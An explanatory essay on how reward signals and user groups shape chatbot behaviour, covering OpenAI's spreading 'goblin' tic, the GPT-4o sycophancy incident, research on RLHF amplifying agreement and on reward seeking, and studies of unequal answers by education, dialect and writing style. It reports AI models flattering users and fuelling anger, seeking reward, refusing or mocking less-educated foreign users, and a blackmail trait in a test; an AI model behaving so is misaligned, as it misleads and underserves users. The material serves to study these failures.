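ChatGPT users could choose a personality for it, including "Nerdy". Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt instructing the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained its models to follow such prompts, using a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this signal gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

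OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases were from a low base, and they did not alarm the company at the time.

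After GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

This concentration doesn't prove that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could by itself lead the model to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

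Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that certain tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores, but it does not show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins may have been more playful throughout, and that may have raised their scores instead. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would settle the question. Either way, reinforcement learning would have made the word more common, because it reinforces the whole of a highly rated answer, including the parts that did not raise the score. In preference training, this is called mean bias.

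### How the habit reached other users

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. That prompt was part of the model's input, so the model could in principle have learned to mention goblins only when it appeared. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it. A habit rewarded in a small part of ChatGPT had reached people who never chose that personality. This is the reverse of most of the earlier examples, in which a large group's pattern was imposed on a small one.

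The equal *relative* rise that OpenAI observed is what one would expect if the model had learned to mention goblins more often in general, with little of the learning tied to the Nerdy prompt. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose that 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.026% of other answers mention a goblin, which is roughly the ratio in ChatGPT. If training triples the odds in both groups, the rates become 5.8% and 0.078%. Both rates have about tripled, but they are still far apart.

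The rest of training may have done nothing to oppose this. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of training steps use the Nerdy reward, that each of these steps raises the log-odds of the model mentioning a goblin by one unit, and that every step affects all users equally. The other 95% of steps would cancel the effect if they lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.053 units each. But a reward for working code or an accurate summary would not normally penalise a harmless metaphor, and the majority of steps can outweigh the minority only on behaviour that the majority's rewards encourage or discourage.

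OpenAI says that reused answers also reinforced the tic. After the reward had made it more common, some of the model's own answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made the tic more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics as well, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

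The evidence for transfer from Nerdy training is good but not conclusive, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. A general push towards a warmer or more playful style could also have raised creature mentions in similar proportions with and without the prompt. Complaints about overfamiliarity after GPT-5.1 make this at least a plausible contributing cause.

### Habits that pay off in many environments

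Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced *trait selection decomposition* in December 2026. This is a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, where an environment is a kind of task together with the reward used for it. One such strategy is to seek reward itself, by working out what the grader will reward and supplying it.

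Training in varied environments could favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment. If all 1,000 steps of a training run use one environment, training can reinforce a local trick and a general strategy up to 1,000 times each. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local trick at most ten times. It can still reinforce the general strategy up to 1,000 times, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. The general strategy can then become more common than the tricks, even if it was much rarer at first.

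*Physics of RL* describes the same trade-off in an earlier toy model. The less inclined a model is at the start to reason about its reward, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning dominates. The boundary between where this reasoning dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

It is less clear whether real models behave like this. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking. They used synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority each preferred, then tracked whose preferences the model followed as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training on automatically checkable tasks, and did not replicate the effect. This suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning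 need not produce a reward-seeker, though one failed replication on one model does not refute the prediction about variety.

A goblin metaphor, like a strategy, can be used in many different tasks. It can describe a bug in a program, an error in a tax return or a stray term in an equation, which may be why the Nerdy reward favoured creature words in about three quarters of the datasets. The prediction therefore fits the spread of goblins from task to task within the Nerdy setting. It explains their spread to other users less well, because goblins apparently earned no reward there. The important condition for that spread is the one in the counting example, that learning in one environment carries over to the others.

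### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The remaining third came from answers that had never involved the Nerdy prompt, and removing a prompt does not change the model's weights.

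For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the mentions immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt to suppress them.

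Filtering out examples that contain certain words may not remove everything that produced those words. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly badly. They studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts did not. One of their hypotheses is that very mild versions of a trait escape the filter and develop into obvious ones. Similarly, the whimsical style behind the goblin metaphors could survive in answers that mention no creatures. It is unknown whether this happened, and harmless metaphors may be easier to filter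 than the traits in Gemini.

OpenAI points out that no evaluation score collapsed, and that a single goblin could even be charming. The case is valuable mainly because the company could trace how a habit spread from one group's setting to everyone else by counting a word. A change in tone or in how readily the model agrees would have been far harder to measure.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

The flattery had appeared a year earlier, in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

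OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but their effects on flattery could have added up. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 0.7 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.3. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 lower, but with all three it scores 0.2 higher. OpenAI named user feedback as a likely contributor because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory also made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

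Before the release, offline evaluations on prepared sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

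The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward. If the new reward worked at all, those ratings should have improved even if the advice had become worse. The test also recorded side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but these too mostly reflect what people like at the time.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its review process so that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for volunteers in some cases, and release notes that listed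 known limitations.

### When preference training increases agreement

User ratings can favour agreeable answers without making a model more agreeable, because the outcome also depends on which answers the model tends to write and how strongly training pushes it towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training does make a model more agreeable. It considers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

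Let p be the probability that the model agrees before training, and let k be the strength of the push towards reward. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k · reward) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If m₁ is the average of this factor among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the correcting ones, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

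Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. A model that is already confident about the facts changes little because of the factor p(1 − p). If m₁ is 1.5 times m₀, a model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 27% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 1.5%.

When the push is weak, the comparison depends on the average reward of each kind of answer. A stronger push gives more influence to the highest scores, which can reverse the result. In an invented example, every correction scores 1, while nine tenths of the agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining tenth, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreement has the lower average reward, at 0.4, so a weak push favors correction.

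| Strength of the push, k | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% |
| 1 | 36.9% |
| 2 | 91.0% |

A developer who first trained a model lightly on this reward would see slightly less flattery and might conclude that the reward discouraged it. Training harder on the same reward produces a model that nearly always agrees with the user.

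Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the people who compared the answers. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they convert the agreeing answer's chance of winning into log-odds, then average over all pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine tenths of the corrections but only 1% of the time against the rest, which are excellent, they win 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

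Annotators can favour answers that agree with whoever is asking, whichever side of a debate that person is on. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides can therefore still train a model to agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias toward agreeing with users. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer and ask if it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all of them could easily have hidden the cases where agreement scored higher.

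They had produced these answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so they also tested answers that a model gave without such instructions. The model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the theory predicts, choosing from more candidates made the chosen answer agree more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

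In theory, subtracting a large enough penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief would prevent training from increasing such agreement. The smallest penalty that works is (1/k) · ln(m₁/m₀), or about 0.85 points for the invented model at k = 1. Shapira and colleagues did not test this in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained against an unreliable one could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

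They conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. This part of their analysis fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o well, because thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT come from the person who wrote the prompt. But the conjecture is untested. The experiments also used short factual questions, whereas some of GPT-4o's worst answers encouraged anger or impulsive decisions, where there may be no false statement to correct.

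### Whether the average hid harm to some users

OpenAI published no breakdown of the A/B results by user group, so it is only an inference that a good average concealed harm to particular users. The example of long and short answers showed that this is possible, and a test on a small number of users would have included few people from any one group.

Groups could have fared differently in at least two ways. First, the model could have learned a misleading cue. Experts are usually right about their own field, so an answer that agrees with them is usually correct. Beginners are wrong more often. A model that learned from both groups to treat agreement as a sign of a good answer would do experts little harm but would reinforce beginners' mistakes. Second, the groups could have had conflicting preferences, with some people enjoying the warmth that others found insincere. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,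 OpenAI's first statement on the incident, gives some support to the second possibility. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the company wrote, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users a choice of several default personalities, and training for one such personality later produced the goblins.

The same statement supports a simpler explanation that does not involve groups. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Nearly all users may like an agreeable answer when they get it and be worse off for it later. In that case, results broken down by group would have looked as good as the average, and only a longer test, or one that judged the advice separately from whether users liked it, would have revealed the problem. This explanation fits the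 published facts at least as well as hidden harm to a minority does. Both could be true, because people who ask ChatGPT about personal decisions have more to lose from bad encouragement than people who ask it to format a table.

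## How much model quality differs between user groups

OpenAI released no results by user group for GPT-4o, but other researchers have measured gaps between groups in two ways. Some train models on one group's prompts and test them on another's. Others ask a trained model the same question several times, changing only the hints about who is asking. Either method can detect a gap without showing whether it comes from a spurious correlation, conflicting preferences or too little training data from a group.

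### Models trained on other people's prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) took the training approach. It used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that also supplied part of Olmo 3's training data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people received free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening prompt and first answer from 479,000 conversations classified as English and divided them by three criteria.

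They split the data by time into twelve equal periods. They grouped users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and by how many prompts they sent per day (few, some or many), treating each IP address as one person. This gave eight groups, because there were too few light users among the late arrivals to form a ninth. They also chose nine cities and regions with enough data, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, to compare by place.

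In each of the 192 settings, the researchers tested whether a model trained on one part of the data could answer prompts from another. For example, they fine-tuned an "outside" model on OpenAI's answers to early light users and a "home" model on answers to late heavy users. Both models then answered 100 new prompts from late heavy users, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. Each training set had 10,000 examples, or 5,000 when the data was split by place. Fine-tuning three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 27 training sets produced 81 outside models. The reported total of 4.68 million training prompts counts the same examples many times, since the 27 sets contain at most 225,000 examples.

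Seegmiller and Preum also measured how similar the prompts were, mainly with a score called MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text are distributed in a model's internal representation. The score is close to 1 when the collections match and close to 0 when they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96 against each other.

| Data divided by | Similarity (MAUVE) | Outside model lost | Outside model won | Tie |
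|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum also give the loss rate across user groups as 88%, but their detailed results average 87.2%. The choice of base model made little difference. Across user groups, the outside models lost 85% of comparisons when the base model was Llama3-8B, 88% when it was the smaller Qwen model and 89% when it was the larger one.

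The researchers read 90 pairs, chosen to show the contrasts clearly, to see what had changed in the prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions. Heavy users often reused the same template, while light users asked about a wider range of things. Prompts from different places differed in subject and sometimes in language. One of the Paris examples was in French, so the English filter had let some non-English prompts through.

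### What the losses measure

The study's summary describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the average of the three loss rates in the table, so it measures how often the outside models lost comparisons, not how much worse their answers were. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose every comparison. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that had a winner. By that standard, the gap over time is small, because the outside models lost 54% of those comparisons, compared with 98% across user groups and 99% across places.

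These losses don't follow the similarity scores. The loss rate across user groups was twice the rate across periods, even though prompts from different groups were slightly more alike. It was also almost the same as the rate across places, where the prompts hardly overlapped. Similarity did seem to matter among the places themselves. California and Tokyo had unusually similar prompts (0.54), and the model trained on Tokyo lost only 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts. But prompts from different periods had the same similarity on average, and there the outside models lost only 44%.

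Part of the explanation is that the time comparison was easier. Its home model trained on all periods up to and including the target period, so its data overlapped with the outside model's. In one example, the outside model trained on periods 0 to 3, the home model trained on periods 0 to 7, and both answered prompts from period 7. About half of the home model's data came from periods the outside model had also trained on. The outside model lost 53% of these comparisons.

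For user groups and places, the home model won almost everywhere. That is a surprisingly lopsided result for two models that start from the same weights and imitate answers from the same company's chatbots. Better training data from some groups can't explain it, because every group served as both the home group and the outside group, and a group with better data would also have tended to win as the outside group.

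One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that the home models were trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the test prompts out of the home model's training data. But if a heavy user sent one template 200 times with a different message pasted in each time, all 200 prompts would count as unique, and some could go into training and others into the test. The home model would then have an advantage on that person's template without being better at serving similar people. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody's prompts appear in both training and test, would show how much of the gap remains. If near-copies matter, the gap should also be smaller when the test prompts come from light users.

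Another limitation of the study is that no model in the group or place comparisons was trained on pooled data. Seegmiller and Preum say they did not investigate mixing data. A developer with prompts from all eight groups would normally train on all of them, and the pooled model might do nearly as well on each group as that group's home model.

The experiment shows poor transfer from one group to another, but not whether spurious correlations caused it. The outside models had no training examples from the target group, an extreme form of thin coverage, but they could also have learned cues that failed on the new prompts. The results also can't reveal conflicting preferences, because GPT-4o chose the winners without input from the users.

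### Questions with a biography attached

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested finished models by keeping the questions fixed and varying only who seemed to be asking. Each multiple-choice question came after a short first-person biography, and the biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin. The questions came from SciQ (1,000 school science questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that target common misconceptions). The researchers ran each test four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released by early 2024.

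The table gives accuracy on SciQ in the country experiments, averaged over a male and a female name. The biographies of highly educated people came from real doctoral students, with names and places changed. The researchers found no suitable biographies of less educated people, so they had GPT-4 write some and then edited them.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
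| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.9% | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Chinese, highly educated | 96.0% | 95.5% | 90.6% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.3% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| American, less educated | 93.9% | 92.0% | 75.4% |
| Chinese, less educated | 94.0% | 83.8% | 73.9% |
| Iranian, less educated | 93.4% | 80.0% | 75.8% |

GPT-4's score fell two or three points when the user was less educated, regardless of country. Claude's score fell far more when the less educated user was also foreign. Llama's score fell about 13 to 15 points for all three less educated groups.

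The biographies in the high- and low-education rows differ in more than education, because people wrote one set and a model wrote the other. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs of biographies with closely matched wording, hobbies and other details. With these, Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 94.1% for the highly educated American and 91.7% for the less educated one, compared with 94.8% and 69.3% for the two Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama scored 67.4% for the highly educated American and 74.3% for the less educated one, the reverse of the expected order. It had scored about 90% for educated Americans with the doctoral students' biographies, so wording must have affected Llama at least as much as education.

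In another set of generated biographies, all three models were also significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for people described as non-native speakers than with no biography, and accuracy fell most for the less educated among them. But Llama's TruthfulQA score rose from 44.1% with no biography to 50.1% for the less educated Iranian in the matched pairs.

Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. It refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography and 3.0% from less educated Americans. The other two models refused less than 2% of questions for every group. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One response included the stage direction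 "speaks in simple, broken English". This suggests that Claude sometimes responded as the person in the biography instead of answering that person's question, so part of the effect may come from confusion about the task.

A science question has the same right answer for everyone, so conflicting preferences between users cannot explain the SciQ result. A lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain it either, because Claude 3 Opus answered most of the questions correctly without a user biography. The result is consistent with Claude relying on a misleading cue in the biography. The study shows that irrelevant details about the user affected Claude's answers, but it does not show how Claude became sensitive to them.

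Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the training data contained prejudice against non-native speakers, and that raters who knew little about a subject rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes. The second idea resembles the earlier example in which agreeing with the user is a good sign for experts but not for beginners. Testing either idea would require access to the training data or a model trained without the suspected examples.

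### Health questions in simpler language

Newer models did better in a related test, although it used different questions and no biographies. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The high-literacy prompts used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy prompts asked for the same information in less technical language. Further changes to the framing brought the total to 4,320 prompts. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

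The models almost never refused or gave evasive answers, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 responses. But all five models gave slightly less useful answers to prompts that showed low health literacy, with fewer explanations, warnings or concrete next steps. The average difference was 0.12 points on a five-point scale for missing substance. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large, at 0.79 points. Colloquial style had no measurable effect on this score. Every model except Llama gave fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones.

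GPT-5.4-mini graded the full set of answers. In a sample, its scores for missing substance matched those of human reviewers exactly 82% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Models that left out more in the benchmark also tended to leave out more when answering 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. This comparison supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't test whether real people with low health literacy get worse answers.

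Xu and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language. This reduced the missing-substance score by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but raised it slightly for DeepSeek. These are averages over all prompts, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of wording narrowed.

A plainly worded question is a much weaker signal than a biography describing someone as uneducated, so these results do not prove that developers have fixed the problem that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. The cause is also less clear, because a model that gives simpler answers to simpler questions may be relying on a misleading cue or giving some people what they want. Xu and colleagues graded answers against a fixed checklist and did not ask people which answer they preferred, so their test cannot separate a misleading cue from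 conflicting preferences. Thin coverage is a less likely explanation, since the models could supply the missing information when the wording was more technical.

### Reward models and African American Language

Dialect could affect a model during training as well as in use, because a reward model may judge answers differently depending on the dialect used. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and rewrote both the prompts and the answers in African American Language. The rewriting followed a set of rules, most of which speakers of the dialect had checked in earlier research.

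All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN. When the prompt was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

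All 17 models also scored the original texts higher than the rewritten ones, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. The rewriting rules may therefore have caused part of the original effect. Dialect speakers judged that text produced by the spelling rules preserved meaning well, but they rated its naturalness only 3 out of 5. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were social-media posts with no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

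The reward models preferred mainstream English answers even when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether this harms speakers of the dialect depends on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English, though other speakers may feel differently.

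Thin coverage is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy. Mire and colleagues showed that African American Language is rare in the preference data used to train reward models. They call this a possible and perhaps partial explanation, because they did not test whether training a reward model on more of the dialect improved accuracy. A misleading cue could also cause the drop, if reward models had learned to treat non-standard spelling as a sign of a bad answer. The accuracy test does not cover conflicting preferences, because the researchers assumed that the better answer remained better after translation. They also did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on the answers people receive is unknown.

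### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

Small changes in how a patient writes can also alter a model's advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of edit to 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some edits added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. Others made the writer sound uncertain or dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender. All were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. The researchers asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test.

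A model's advice can change when it answers the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining variation in advice on whether the patient should manage at home. The last column counts cases where a model switched to recommending self-care although clinicians had advised against it.

| Edit | Advice changed | Wrong switch to self-care |
|---|---|---|
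| Dramatic language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Typing errors | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |
| All capitals | +5.4 points | +2.9 points |

The last column measures only harmful changes in one direction. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the additional errors. But in a separate test with simulated conversations based on 1,333 medical cases, adding typing errors, extra spaces or other edits reduced overall diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points.

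The edits often affected women more than men. After most edits, the models were more likely to wrongly tell women that they didn't need to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of general brittleness, and say they do not expect a given edit to shift advice consistently in one direction. This is a sensible reading. A model that had learned to associate typing errors with minor illness should mainly shift its advice towards self-care, but typing errors produced a total shift towards self-care of only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, even though they increased the share of cases in which advice changed by 7 percentage points. Dramatic language fits the idea of a misleading cue better, since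 it caused the largest shift towards less care.

The correct medical advice does not depend on spelling, so conflicting preferences do not explain the result. The experiment cannot show whether the models had seen too few messages with such errors, had learned a misleading cue, or were unstable. It also included no messages from the people the edits were meant to represent, such as patients with limited English. A program inserted random typing errors, which do not reproduce how second-language speakers write, and a Llama model wrote the uncertain and dramatic versions.

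### Different cues for the same group

Two papers from 2026 raise a more general problem with experiments that use a name, a biography or a dialect to represent a group. If these cues are interchangeable, different cues for the same group should change a model's answers in similar ways. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The experiments signalled race through first names, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

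For each request, the researchers recorded how adding a cue changed the answer, then measured how closely these changes correlated across requests. The correlation averaged about 0.66 between different cues meant to signal the same race, but was about 0.98 when the same type of cue was used for different races. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

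A model can treat two groups unequally even when its outputs for them are highly correlated. If it recommended $5,000 less to every Black applicant than to an otherwise identical white applicant, the correlation would be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced larger ones. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones, although the legal questions were the same.

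One reason is that Llama 3.1 rarely inferred the user's race from some cues. When asked to guess, it correctly identified Black users 99.4% of the time after an explicit statement of race, about 15% of the time from dialect, between 5% and 12% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. The cues also changed the text's reading level. Adding an earlier conversation raised it by four and a half to five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level affected the answers independently of race, so a difference that looks racial may partly reflect longer sentences and harder words.

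Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues for age, gender and race or ethnicity. They asked seven models 1,666 questions, including requests for advice, medical claims to check and political writing tasks. Correlations between the cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found. The two papers don't really disagree, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused. Most models will tell anyone with chest pain to see a doctor, and such similar answers raise the correlation even when the cues have different effects.

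The cues still led to different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 pairings of a task with a user attribute (age, gender or race) for significant differences between groups. They found differences in one pairing when the system prompt contained a name, in 20 when the user stated their group, and in nine when the cue was real people's earlier conversations. Only two of those nine showed the same pattern of differences with any other cue.

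Weeber and colleagues regard earlier conversations as the most realistic cue, but they used only five conversations for each group and did not control their topics. A significant difference between older and younger users could therefore come from the topics of those few conversations. More conversations per group, matched by topic, would make the comparison more reliable.

These findings weaken the biography study mainly as a measure of everyday harm. Explicit descriptions at the start of the user's message produced more differences than any other type of cue, but few people introduce themselves as uneducated before asking a science question. A chatbot that stores facts about its users comes closer to the study's setup. Llama's contradictory results with two kinds of biography also seem less surprising if a cue's wording can matter more than the group it describes.

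The objection is weaker when the group is defined by how its members write. Many Black Americans do not write to chatbots in African American Language, so a test of the dialect can't measure how a model treats Black users in general. But if a reward model makes more mistakes on natural text in that dialect, the result is relevant to everyone who writes that way, whatever their race. The same is true of people who describe symptoms in plain language. Xu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by treating health literacy as a property of the prompt and making no claim about the writer's education.

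## Finding failures that average scores hide

Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 80% of prompts in every user group. An update then lowers the success rate to 60% in a group that supplies 1% of the prompts and changes nothing for anyone else. The average falls by 1% of 20 points, from 80% to 79.8%.

### How many prompts a test needs

Imagine that the old and new versions each answer their own random sample of prompts. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs approximately this many prompts:

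n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

| Test | Calculation | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.161) / 0.002² | about 630,000 |
| The affected group | 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.2² | about 80 |

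The difference is so large because pooling makes the fall 100 times smaller and the formula divides by its square. A developer who can't select the group's prompts in advance needs a random sample of about 8,000 to get 80 of them, which is still far fewer than 630,000. If both versions get the same prompts and their results differ on 5% of them, the pooled test needs only about 98,000.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the update changed nothing. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the number of prompts needed per group from about 80 to about 150 for 20 groups and 240 for 1,000 groups. The requirement per group grows much more slowly than the number of groups, but few developers will have 240 graded prompts from each of 1,000 groups.

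A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. It sorts the m test results by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m. The developer then reports the first k results.

### Scores for known groups

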